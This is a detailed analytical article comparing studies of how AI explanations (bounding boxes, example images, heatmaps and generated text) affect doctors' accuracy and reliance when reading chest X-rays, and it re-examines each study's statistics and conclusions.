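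The article's results table makes these figures look more precise than they are. It gives standard errors of about one percentage point for accuracy with wrong advice, but the counts in the same table imply about three. The printed values match a calculation that divides by the square root of the total number of answers (1,735) instead of the number in each group. Readers who rely on them could mistake the 2.5-point difference for a nearly significant one. The p-values come from a separate regression.

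A much smaller experiment suggests that doctors may also differ in ways an average doesn't show. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's boxes and later without them. All three were more accurate with boxes on X-rays where the AI was right. On X-rays where the AI had missed a finding, two radiologists did somewhat better in the session with boxes, but the third got only 17% correct, compared with 67% in the session without them. Because the radiologists had no AI advice in the session without boxes, the experiment can't separate the effect of the marking from that of the advice.

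### The hernia and the broken rib

The article also reports accuracy for each case:

| Correct diagnosis | Advice right: box | Advice right: example | Wrong suggestion | Advice wrong: box | Advice wrong: example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest | 94% | 90% | Pneumonia | 21% | 39% |
| Dislocated collarbone | 100% | 94% | Plaque on the lung lining | 13% | 30% |
| Hiatus hernia | 97% | 80% | Normal chest | 22% | 20% |
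| Right pneumothorax | 97% | 97% | Pneumonia | 27% | 26% |
| Pneumonia | 94% | 96% | Congested lung vessels | 48% | 58% |
| Broken rib | 64% | 46% | Lung nodule | 22% | 6% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 99% | 90% | Pneumonia | 17% | 20% |
| Left pneumothorax | 96% | 90% | Pneumonia | 21% | 18% |

When the advice was right, accuracy was higher with boxes than with examples in seven of the eight cases, though in one of them by less than a point. Much of the average gain of 7.5 points comes from two cases, the hernia (17 points) and the broken rib (18 points). Without them, accuracy is 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with examples, a gain of 3.7 points.

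It makes sense that a box would help most here, because the hernia is easy to overlook and a fracture is a small break in one of many ribs. A typical X-ray of somebody else's broken rib doesn't show which of this patient's ribs to examine. In the other six cases, doctors with examples were already right so often that boxes could add little. Similarly, in the 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially only on the hardest case.

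The 7.5-point average gain is specific to this set of cases, though that doesn't make it wrong. The gain might well have been larger with more subtle fractures in the set, and would probably have been smaller with more obvious pneumonias. In the article's regression, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.4 times as high when correct advice came with a box as when it came with an example. That figure also averages over the same eight patients.

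When the advice was wrong, doctors shown boxes were less accurate than those shown examples in four cases and more accurate in the other four. In the case of the healthy chest, 6 of 28 doctors with boxes (21%) correctly called it normal, compared with 11 of 28 with examples (39%). Chance could easily produce such a gap, so it is weak evidence that a box round a harmless shadow makes pneumonia more believable.

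The result was reversed for the broken rib, which 6 of 27 doctors got right with a box and 2 of 31 with an example. The box around the supposed nodule may have drawn attention to the ribs and, in a few cases, to the fracture. If so, a box on a wrong suggestion can sometimes help by making the doctor look more closely at the right area. This explanation is also a guess, because there were so few answers.

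### Stated confidence and the doctor's training

ChestAId's confidence figures were random numbers. A wrong suggestion was as likely to come with 94% as with 65%, so doctors could not use the figure to judge whether a suggestion was right. The figure still seemed to affect which doctors benefited from boxes when the advice was right (adjusted p = .04 for the combined effect of explanation, confidence and expertise). The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. A value above 1 means doctors did better with boxes than with examples.

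| | Stated confidence 80–94% | Stated confidence 65–79% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 5.1 (p = .002) | 1.1 (p = .84) |
| Radiologists | 1.8 (p = .28) | 3.1 (p = .03) |

Boxes had a clear advantage for non-experts only when the AI appeared confident, while for radiologists the advantage was significant only when the AI appeared unsure. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-experts are especially swayed by a box when the AI appears confident, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of an example image when it appears unsure.

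A simpler explanation is possible, because the box and the example changed along with the percentage on the screen. At 80% and above, the box fitted the abnormality more closely and the example was a classic one. Below 80%, the box was looser and the example subtler. Non-experts may have needed a tight box to recognize the finding, whatever the percentage. Radiologists may have managed with a loose box but had trouble matching an X-ray with an unclear example. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the percentage, because the team deliberately varied all three together to imitate a realistic tool.

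For radiologists, boxes had a significant advantage at low confidence and a non-significant one at high confidence, but judging from the published p-values, the difference between those advantages could be due to chance. The contrast is clearer for non-experts, but it still depends on few errors. When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes made 42 errors in total, 25 of them on the broken rib. That averages about ten errors for each of the four combinations of doctor type and confidence level.

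What the table does show is that boxes can have an advantage for radiologists too, which the 2023 arrow experiment left uncertain.

### What doctors thought of the explanations

Doctors rated how useful the advice was on a scale from −4 to 4. Those with boxes rated it about a third of a point higher, but the team does not count this as evidence of an effect (p = .07, or .37 after correction). Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses was almost the same in both groups. AuntMinnie's headline, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, is therefore misleading. Radiologists did better with boxes under some conditions, but nobody asked them which explanation they preferred.

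Prinster and colleagues conclude that explanations affected doctors who were unaware of it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI for scoring sleep recordings, goes a little further, describing the influence as largely below conscious awareness. It also says that boxes improved accuracy, but doesn't mention that they did so only when the AI's advice was correct.

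Each doctor saw only boxes or only examples, so none could compare how the same cases would have gone with the other kind of explanation. The two groups' similar ratings therefore don't show that doctors who used both would fail to notice the difference. In other studies, doctors who could compare displays did report preferences. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) asked 33 physicians to judge several explanations, and a box combined with a written report got the best ratings for being understandable, complete, quick and applicable. However, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses, so their ratings don't guarantee good judgement.

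The choice of comparison can also change a survey's result. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British radiologists assessed the spread of lung cancer with a simulated AI. They were more willing to adopt the tool with any of three kinds of explanation, including a global one, than with none. This result is compatible with the ChestAId ratings, because doctors may value having an explanation without caring much which kind they get.

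Both groups rated right advice as more useful than wrong advice, radiologists by 1.23 points and non-experts by 0.39. These gaps are close to those Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 on a different scale. Doctors were also less confident in their diagnoses after wrong advice, but both groups spent less than a second longer on it than on right advice.

### What "simple trust" measures

The concern that boxes encourage overreliance comes mainly from a measure called simple trust, a term from philosophy. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines simple trust as relying on another person or a machine without planning to look for, or think through, any more information about whether it is up to the task. For example, a tourist who doesn't speak the language simply trusts a stranger when following the stranger's hand signals to the hotel. The tourist doesn't need to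 believe that the stranger is reliable. The definition doesn't include how quickly the tourist sets off.

Prinster and colleagues measured how strongly a doctor's final diagnosis agreed or disagreed with the AI's advice, divided by the seconds the doctor spent on that advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one, and slow decisions of either kind score close to zero.

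Simple trust, which the team describes as "reliance without verification", was 1.32 points higher with boxes than with examples (adjusted p = .048). The difference was almost the same for right advice alone (1.37) and wrong advice alone (1.32, adjusted p = .03). The team concludes that boxes may make doctors rely too much on wrong advice.

In an invented example, 75 of 100 doctors accept a wrong suggestion and 25 reject it. If full agreement counts as 100 and full disagreement as −100, their average is 50. If each doctor takes 23.5 seconds, the experiment's average for doctors given examples with wrong advice, the simple trust score is 50 ÷ 23.5, or about 2.1. If 100 other doctors make the same decisions in 19.6 seconds each, the average with boxes, their score is about 2.6. Simple trust is a fifth higher in the second group, although the same number of doctors followed the wrong advice.

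Real times vary, which makes speed matter even more. In this example, a doctor who agrees after 20 seconds contributes 5 points to the average, and one who agrees after 4 seconds contributes 25. A few quick clicks on "accept" can therefore affect the result more than a larger number of considered decisions.

The published results suggest that much of the increase in simple trust with boxes came from doctors working faster. With right advice, doctors with boxes spent 16% less time than those with examples and agreed with the AI more often, as their higher accuracy shows. With wrong advice, they spent 17% less time and were about as accurate as those with examples. If agreement had been the main reason for the higher scores, simple trust should have risen noticeably more with right advice than with wrong advice, but it rose by about the same amount. This isn't conclusive, because with wrong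 advice, boxes might have led some doctors to replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, which would raise agreement without changing accuracy. The share of doctors in each group who accepted each wrong suggestion would settle the question.

Psychologists have had similar trouble with the inverse efficiency score, which divides response time by the share of correct answers. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, traced the score's history. They cite simulations in which it mostly followed response time and showed large differences between groups that differed only in how much accuracy they gave up for speed. Researchers had used it for decades on the authority of works that never recommended it. Simple trust combines time with agreement, not accuracy, so the simulations don't carry over directly, but they are a good reason to look at time and agreement separately.

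Looked at separately, the components support a narrower conclusion than the one in the headlines. Doctors with boxes dealt with wrong advice faster, but there is no good evidence that they were wrong more often. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, told RSNA that doctors with boxes "tended to trust the AI diagnosis more quickly", whether or not it was accurate. The press release opens with the stronger suggestion of overreliance.

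Even the faster decisions have two possible explanations. Doctors may have taken the box as proof and skipped the check, which would be simple trust in the philosophers' sense. Or they may have checked faster, because a box lets them go straight to the marked spot, whereas an example image requires reading a text and comparing two X-rays. Under the second explanation, boxes would save about four seconds per case without making doctors less careful. The team recorded how long doctors kept the X-ray open and used it as a control variable. Comparing how often each group went back to the image after seeing the advice would test more directly whether they had verified it.

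### When would boxes be the better choice?

If boxes help with right advice and possibly hurt with wrong advice, the better display depends on the share of cases, *p*, in which the AI is right. On the experiment's averages, boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI is right and lower it by 2.5 points when it is wrong, so their net effect is 7.5*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*). Boxes are therefore the better display when the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time.

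If the AI is right 75% of the time, as in the experiment, doctors with boxes would reach the correct diagnosis in about 75.5% of cases (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6), and doctors with examples in about 70.5%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the figures are about 86% and 79%. These figures assume that doctors would respond to each suggestion in the same way however accurate the tool was. In reality, they would soon stop relying on a tool that was usually wrong.

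A break-even point of 25% sounds comfortably low, but the estimate is fragile:

| Assumption | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong | Break-even | Net gain at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 25% | 5.0 points |
| Each case counts equally | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 32% | 4.6 points |
| Without the hernia and broken rib | 3.7 points | 6.1 points | 62% | 1.2 points |
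| Both effects at the unfavourable end of their 95% intervals | 4.1 points | 10.7 points | 72% | 0.4 points |

Removing the hernia and the broken rib raises the break-even point so much because it takes away the two largest gains with right advice and the one clear advantage of boxes with wrong advice. Choosing which cases to drop after seeing the results is not a fair test, and doctors need help with hard cases more than with easy ones. The row still shows how much the answer depends on two patients. The last row is deliberately pessimistic. If both effects were at the favourable end, boxes would help with wrong advice too, and there would be no break-even point.

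A break-even point of 62% or 72% could matter in practice. Software usually draws a mark only when it reports a finding, so the relevant figure is the share of reported findings that are real. That share was between 34% and 53% for the research networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested. Boxes would still be the better choice for such a tool on the published totals, but examples would be better on the less favourable assumptions.

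The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but an error the doctor shares with the AI may be worse than one the doctor makes by overruling it. A colleague who looks at the case later can see a disagreement, whereas a shared error may go unreviewed for some time. In 100 cases with an AI that is right 75% of the time, boxes prevent about 5.6 errors where the advice is right and add about 0.6 where it is wrong. Each added error would therefore have to be nine times as harmful as a prevented one for the two displays to do equal harm. Without the hernia and the broken rib, less than twice as harmful would be enough.

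Giving more weight to errors made with wrong advice also magnifies the uncertainty, because that part of the experiment has the fewest answers. If all errors count equally and the AI is right 75% of the time, boxes have an advantage of 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. If errors made with wrong advice count three times as much, the advantage falls to the equivalent of 3.7 points, and the interval runs from about −3 to 10. These intervals treat all answers as independent and take the eight cases as given, so the true uncertainty is larger. A hospital that worries equally about both kinds of error has some reason to choose boxes over typical examples, but one that mainly fears being misled by the AI can't tell from this experiment which display is safer.

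## Heatmap or confirmed example images: the UCLA experiment

In December 2024, Solomon and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) posted a preprint of an experiment that, unlike the Johns Hopkins and Maryland one, included readings without AI. When the AI was wrong, the UCLA experiment's doctors also reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, but they did just as badly on the same images without AI.

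### Four images of the suggested disease

The participants were 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four conditions: no AI, the AI's label alone, the label with a heatmap, and the label with four X-rays of other patients with confirmed cases of the suggested disease. The AI was right on eight of the 12. The X-rays were static images, unlike the adjustable ones radiologists use at work.

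The team calls its example images "2-factor retrieval" because the AI first has to retrieve the right images, and the doctor then has to recognize the same disease in the patient. If the AI suggests a mass but the patient has an enlarged heart, the four example X-rays of masses should look different from the patient's, and the doctor should reject the label. The team argues that a heatmap doesn't allow this kind of check.

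The theory behind this comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the answer. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out, for example, a line drawn through the maze lets anyone confirm it quickly. Fok sorted earlier experiments by whether their explanations allowed such a check, and classed similar and typical images among those that did not. An X-ray's resemblance to four cases of pneumonia doesn't prove that the patient has pneumonia, because other diseases can look the same.

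The first factor also adds little protection, because the software retrieves images by their label, and a wrong label brings up four genuine images of the wrong disease. Catching the error then depends on the doctor comparing those images with the patient's X-ray. The Johns Hopkins and Maryland team used a single typical example as a global explanation, whereas four examples at least show how much a disease varies.

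A test with lay people gives some reason for doubt. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with AI advice that was right seven times. People who had named the right species and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 89% of the time when the advice had no explanation, 79% when it came with similar example images, and 73% when it came with examples and highlighting. Combined, the two groups with examples did significantly worse than the group without an explanation. The examples seem to have made wrong advice more convincing, though the result may not carry over to experts reading X-rays.

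### Small differences between the displays

| Condition | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Implied accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Label only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Label and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Label and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted two to one because the AI made two right suggestions for every wrong one. In the discussion, the UCLA team credits the examples with the "highest overall accuracy (70%)", but that figure matches the 69% for images where the AI was right. Over all images, doctors with examples were right about 55% of the time. This may be loose wording, since the previous sentence is about correct advice, but a reader who takes it literally will think the display worked much better than it did.

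Each condition had about 207 answers, roughly 138 on images where the AI's advice was right and 69 on images where it was wrong. Answers given without AI are grouped by the same images. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, about eight percentage points either side of each figure in the first column and ten in the second. These intervals are approximate because they treat all answers as independent.

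Correct advice clearly helped, and even the plain label raised accuracy by 19 points. The examples added another five points, or about seven answers out of 138, and the heatmap added one point. Chance could easily explain both of these additional gains. The interval for the examples' advantage over the label alone runs from about −6 to +16 points, and a reliable test of a five-point difference would need around 1,400 answers per condition, ten times as many as the team had.

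If the examples let doctors check the label, they should help most when the label is wrong. But accuracy with wrong advice was 27% both with the examples and with the label alone. This isn't decisive evidence against the verification idea, because here too a doctor who rejected a wrong label but chose another wrong diagnosis got no credit.

The experiment may also have been an unfair test of heatmaps, because heatmaps that often mark the wrong place reveal little about how well accurate ones would work. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) published the X-ray collection used in the experiment and the network used for the labels and heatmaps. They converted the network's heatmaps into boxes and counted a location as correct if more than a tenth of the box lay inside a radiologist's box. Even by this lenient standard, the network located only 16% of nodules and 46% of pneumothoraces,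 though it located 99% of enlarged hearts.

### Radiologists, experience and low confidence

According to the preprint's abstract, the examples particularly helped radiologists and doctors with low confidence in their answers. When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with examples, 60% with the label alone and 50% with a heatmap. The whole group had the same five-point gain over the label alone, so that gain isn't particular to radiologists.

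The team also concludes that heatmaps harm radiologists, based on a difference of about five answers. The 25 radiologists each saw about two correct suggestions per condition, which gives about 50 answers per condition, and they scored ten points lower with the heatmap than with the label alone. If the drop is real, radiologists may have rejected correct labels because the heatmap patch was badly placed. Non-radiologists scored about 70% with the same display, perhaps because they were more willing to accept the label whatever the heatmap showed.

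When the AI's advice was right and came with example images, doctors with up to about ten years of experience scored around 70%, and more experienced doctors scored around 65%. The team infers that examples are most useful to less experienced doctors. Supporting that inference would require comparing how much each group gained over seeing the label alone, since the less experienced doctors may simply have followed the AI more.

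When the AI's advice was right, accuracy was lower on hard images than on easy ones in every condition except the heatmap condition, where it was about the same. In the Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment, boxes helped most with the hernia and the broken rib, which were also hard to see. Both results fit the idea that a mark is most useful when the doctor might otherwise miss the spot. But the UCLA result is based on only a few X-rays, because the 12 images were split by difficulty and by whether the AI was right.

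Among answers in which doctors had little confidence, about 30% were right with examples, 15% with the label alone and 10% with a heatmap. The team presents this as a threefold advantage over heatmaps. But doctors rated their confidence with the display in front of them, so the display may have affected which answers they rated low. If examples made some doctors less confident in correct answers, the low-confidence group would look more accurate even if no diagnosis had improved. The groups may also be very small. If each display produced 20 low-confidence answers, 30% and 10% would be six and two correct answers. Average confidence barely changed between displays, or between right and wrong advice.

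### Hard images or bad advice?

Doctors with a heatmap were right 65% of the time when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong. Doctors without AI scored 45% and 24% on the same two sets of images, so right advice raised accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice did no measurable harm. Without the no-AI condition, the 40-point gap among doctors with a heatmap would have looked like strong evidence of overreliance. About half of that gap must come from the images, because doctors who saw no advice had a gap of 21 points. The rest comes from the benefit of right advice.

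Faint or hidden disease is hard for both a network and a doctor to detect, so the images an AI gets wrong are often ones doctors would get wrong too. The UCLA team suggests treating the images its AI got right as the easy ones. Radiologists may not allow for this overlap. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, another experiment with radiologists, found that they treat the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If the AI and the radiologist tend to fail on the same images, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

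The same problem affects the ETH Zurich and LMU Munich experiment, where some radiologists who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistakes without it. It doesn't affect the Johns Hopkins and Maryland comparison of right and wrong advice, because the doctors who got wrong advice on each image were chosen at random.

The UCLA results don't establish the team's further conclusion that doctors fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. Doctors without AI got only 24% of these images right, so wrong advice could have turned only about 17 of the 69 answers in each AI condition from right to wrong. If the UCLA doctors had given up a fifth of their right answers, as the bird-watchers who saw examples did, accuracy would have fallen from 24% to 19%, a drop far too small for this experiment to detect. Doctors might also have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's,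 which wouldn't have changed their accuracy.

### The comparison that separates the two

The no-AI condition shows only on average how doctors would have done without advice. An answer recorded before the advice appears shows it case by case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and Casolin and colleagues both use two measures based on such first answers:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
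- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, the case counts towards neither. Most studies would record it as overreliance if the person kept the same answer.

Mistakes that readers make before seeing AI advice can account for most of their apparent overreliance on it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without an AI that showed a label, a confidence figure and a heatmap. In the AI condition, the students gave a yes-or-no answer before they saw the advice. They ended up agreeing with wrong advice in 15.6% of 2,550 decisions, or about 398, but only 59 decisions went from right to wrong after the advice appeared.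 The students had therefore already made at least 85% of these mistakes before they saw the advice.

Even with the right comparison, researchers can interpret the same pattern in opposite ways. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The paper interprets this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance, while the UCLA team interpreted a similar asymmetry as a sign of independence. Accuracy alone can't support either interpretation, because wrong advice would leave it unchanged whether people ignored the advice or followed it only on questions they would have missed anyway.

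### Were the "wrong" images really wrong?

A low score in every condition could also mean that the reference diagnosis was mistaken. Wang and colleagues labelled their 108,948 X-rays with software that searched the radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 images for each label in a later version of the collection. Counting any image that could plausibly show the disease, he confirmed 76% of the nodule labels, 74% of those for fluid around the lung, 70% of those for an enlarged heart and 64% of those for a mass. By a standard closer to clinical practice, he confirmed 46% of the mass labels.

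If the UCLA team took its reference diagnoses from these labels, the AI may have been right about one or more of the four images counted as its errors. Doctors who read such an image correctly would lose a point with or without AI.

The knee experiment shows how much this can matter. Baltay and colleagues had a radiologist and two trainees grade the images again, and they found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous for a yes or no. Leaving those out lowered the measured overreliance from 15.6% to 11.4%, and using the new diagnoses for the remaining 27 lowered it to 7.8%, although the students' decisions were the same throughout. The new readers often disagreed with one another too, so their diagnoses aren't necessarily correct. But only four images are in question at UCLA, so a single changed diagnosis would alter a quarter of the evidence on wrong advice.

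## Heatmap, text or both: the Oxford experiment

The UCLA experiment included only four images on which the AI was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included 24, and tested a kind of explanation that the earlier chest X-ray experiments lacked, a short text giving the AI's reasons. The 85 participants liked the text best and the heatmap least. But when the AI was wrong, they followed it more often with text alone than with a heatmap or with both. The explanations made no significant difference over right and wrong advice combined.

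### Eighty X-rays, four displays

The participants ranged from medical students to radiologists in training, mostly in Britain and Romania. The team wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI but might still want its help, so applicants first had to read three test X-rays. Participants received a $38 voucher for the hour, and the best-scoring fifth received double. One of the researchers was Susanne Gaube, who had led the 2021 and 2023 experiments.

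Each X-ray came with information about the patient and one suggested finding. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They read 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. They believed each display came from a different AI model, but the same network made all the suggestions, and 70% of its suggestions were correct with each display.

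The order of the displays varied at random. Each image appeared equally often with each display, so no display had easier images than another. There were about 510 answers per display on wrong advice, from 24 different errors. The Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment had eight errors.

Nobody read an X-ray without advice, so the experiment can't show how much harm the wrong advice itself did. The scoring is easier to interpret than in the Johns Hopkins and UCLA experiments, because participants who rejected a wrong suggestion did not also have to name the true diagnosis.

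### How the software produced its reasons

The network that chose the finding was a DenseNet, which condensed each X-ray into 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM turned these into a heatmap. A second network, of the type used in language models, generated the text explanation word by word from the same feature maps and the chosen finding. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence, with details such as location, size and the radiologist's certainty.

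The DenseNet chose the finding before the second network wrote the text, so the text could not serve as a check on the finding. If the DenseNet wrongly chose pneumonia, the second network still generated a sentence about pneumonia, worded the way radiologists write when they have seen the disease. Some sentences sounded sure and others hedged, as in the reports, but the hedged ones did not necessarily accompany the mistakes.

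The software was deliberately imperfect, with an average AUC of 0.75 across the findings. Its explanations could also be wrong when its advice was right, which makes them a more realistic test than the arrows and boxes that radiologists placed for the Gaube et al. and Johns Hopkins experiments.

### Rating the explanations from 1 to 7

Before the experiment, three experienced radiologists judged 160 X-rays with the AI's suggestions. Their majority vote decided whether the advice was right, with "maybe present" counting as present. They also rated the heatmap, the text and the two together from 1 to 7 for explanation correctness, meaning how clinically accurate the information was.

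When the advice was right, they rated how correctly the explanation supported it. When the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to signs relevant to the suggested finding. For example, if the AI wrongly reported pneumonia in a patient with a hazy patch at the bottom of one lung, a heatmap over the patch could score well, because haze is relevant to pneumonia. A heatmap over the shoulder would score badly.

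Kayser and colleagues averaged the three ratings to get each explanation's score, then chose 80 of the X-rays so that high and low scores were both well represented. They dropped images that one radiologist had marked "definitely present" and another "not present". Even on the remaining images the radiologists agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the reference answers are debatable.

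Splitting the scores at the median gives four combinations of advice and explanation. Kayser and colleagues illustrate each with one X-ray:

| Advice | Explanation | Team's term | Suggested finding in the example | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | Atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) | Caught the error more often than with no explanation |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | Rejected the right finding more often than with no explanation |
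| Wrong | Good | Misleading | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | Accepted the error more often than with no explanation |
| Right | Good | Convincing | Pneumonia | Mostly agreed, especially with text |

In the revealing and convincing combinations, the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice. The paper calls these explanations "insightful" and the mismatched ones "deceptive", though no one intended to deceive.

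### Accuracy with each display

The team's percentages are predictions from a regression, not raw counts. The regression estimates a participant's chance of answering correctly based on whether the advice was right, which display the participant saw, and how the radiologists had rated the explanation. It allows a better explanation to help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, by amounts that can differ between displays. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill and image difficulty.

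The images varied much more than the people. For an answer with a 75% chance of being correct, the fitted model implies that a typical harder image would lower the chance to about 64%, while a typical weaker participant would lower it only to about 70%. ("Typical" here means one standard deviation from the average.)

When the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with a heatmap and 7.3 points lower than with both (p < .05 for each). If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between text alone and a heatmap runs from just above zero to about 12 points.

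Text alone also led people to accept more of the AI's suggestions overall, 67.3% compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations. Because 70% of the suggestions were right, a rough estimate is that in 100 images, text would cause about two more errors where the AI was wrong and about one and a half fewer where it was right. These nearly cancel out, which is why overall accuracy barely differed. By the same estimate, text would do better than the other explanations if the AI were right more than about three-quarters of the time.

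The results for text alone suggest an answer to the question that the 2023 arrow experiment left open: text made participants more ready to agree with the advice but did not improve their judgement. This readiness helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with a heatmap, because a poor text discouraged them less from accepting the advice than a poor heatmap did.

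Heatmaps had a different effect. When their quality did not match the advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation (p < .05). With heatmap and text together, the loss was 3.9 points (p = .06). When explanation and advice matched, having both was the best display by some distance:

| Display | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched | Difference from no explanation |
|---|---|---|
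| No explanation | 77.3% | |
| Text | 76.5% | −0.8 points |
| Heatmap | 79.1% | +1.8 points |
| Heatmap and text | 83.6% | +6.3 points |

The paper reports only the figure for text and the gaps between the combined display and the others; the rest of the table is calculated from these. Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the visual and written clues to judge whether the AI was right. For instance, if the text describes a patch at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right lung, the reader has a reason to doubt the AI that neither explanation gives alone.

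### How firm are these results?

The team compared the four displays in pairs, six in all, within several groups of images. With so many tests, some p-values will fall below .05 by chance. Kayser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They single out the benefit of heatmap and text together, when explanation and advice matched, as surviving the correction, while some other effects did not. The evidence is weaker for the harm from text with wrong advice and from mismatched heatmaps, since the paper reports their uncorrected p-values only as below .05, whereas the p-value for the combined display was below .005.

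The size of the surviving effect is less clear, because the paper gives the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another, apparently for the same comparison.

The baseline also has a problem. Advice without an explanation has no explanation score, so the team sorted those images by the average score of the other three displays. An X-ray with a good heatmap and a poor text can therefore fall in one group for the heatmap and another for the text, and the baseline may contain a somewhat different set of images from either group. The regression's adjustment for difficult images reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

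The researchers also did not assign good and poor explanations at random. When a heatmap of a wrong finding scores well, the image usually contains something that resembles the disease, which might fool a doctor even without the heatmap. Kayser and colleagues report that when the advice was wrong and the text comparatively good, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation (p < .05). That figure is based on about a dozen images or fewer, because only 24 had wrong advice. Researchers could separate the effect of the text from that of the image by writing a good and a poor explanation for the same wrong suggestion and showing each to half the readers.

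The comparison of text with heatmaps over all 24 wrong suggestions uses the same images for both, so it is more trustworthy than the comparisons that depend on the ratings. But it doesn't show whether text misled people or heatmaps helped them.

### A good explanation of a wrong answer

A doctor can't sort explanations into matched and mismatched without knowing whether the advice is right, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. For example, the AI might suggest pneumonia and accurately describe haze at the base of the right lung. This explanation is convincing if the patient has pneumonia but misleading if the haze is a collapsed area of lung, and the doctor sees the same screen in both cases.

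A hospital therefore can't get the 6.3-point gain without also accepting the losses from mismatched explanations, so the overall benefit depends on how often explanations match the advice. Based on the published figures, heatmap and text together would beat no explanation if more than about 38% of explanations matched, or 48% if the true gain is 4.3 points. A heatmap alone would need about 73%. Errors in the estimated effects would change these thresholds.

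In routine use, the correctness of the explanation might match the correctness of the advice more often than it did in the experiment. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations were usually much less correct when the advice was wrong, and they selected images partly to even out these scores. A hospital using the same software would see unselected cases, so explanations might be more useful there than the study's overall result suggests.

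Better software could remove that advantage, however. If a text generator could find real, relevant signs for any diagnosis, right or wrong, all its explanations would score well, and those supporting wrong suggestions would be misleading. Doctors would benefit from software whose explanations get visibly worse when its advice is wrong, but training it on radiologists' polished sentences isn't designed to produce that.

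Heatmaps sometimes do get visibly worse. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the lower the radiologists had scored them. Their ratings of text and of the combined display showed no such pattern. A reader can see at a glance that a patch over the shoulder is wrong, but has to go back to the X-ray to check a false sentence about faint shadows. But Chapagai and colleagues found that obviously misplaced patches were rare with their networks, so a doctor can't rely on them as a warning.

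Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found only six that explicitly measured whether explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of wrong advice. Two reported an improvement, two reported harm, and the other two found no effect or mixed results. Both improvements came from displays designed to counter overreliance, one of which presented contrasting explanations.

### Time and preference

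| Display | Average time per image | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 36.0 seconds | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Heatmap | 39.6 seconds | 3.11 | 6.7% |
| Text | 42.8 seconds | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Heatmap and text | 43.1 seconds | 2.05 | 40.0% |

Each increase in time was significant except the last, from text alone to text with a heatmap. Heatmap and text together would add about 12 minutes per 100 X-rays. These times exclude the 5.1% of answers that took more than two minutes, which the team attributed to interruptions. On average, people spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones.

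The heatmap did not slow readers down in the ETH Zurich and LMU Munich experiment, but those readers were radiologists looking for one kind of abnormality. The Oxford participants were less expert and had to consider six findings that can all appear as white or hazy areas, so knowing the location is less useful for deciding which finding is present.

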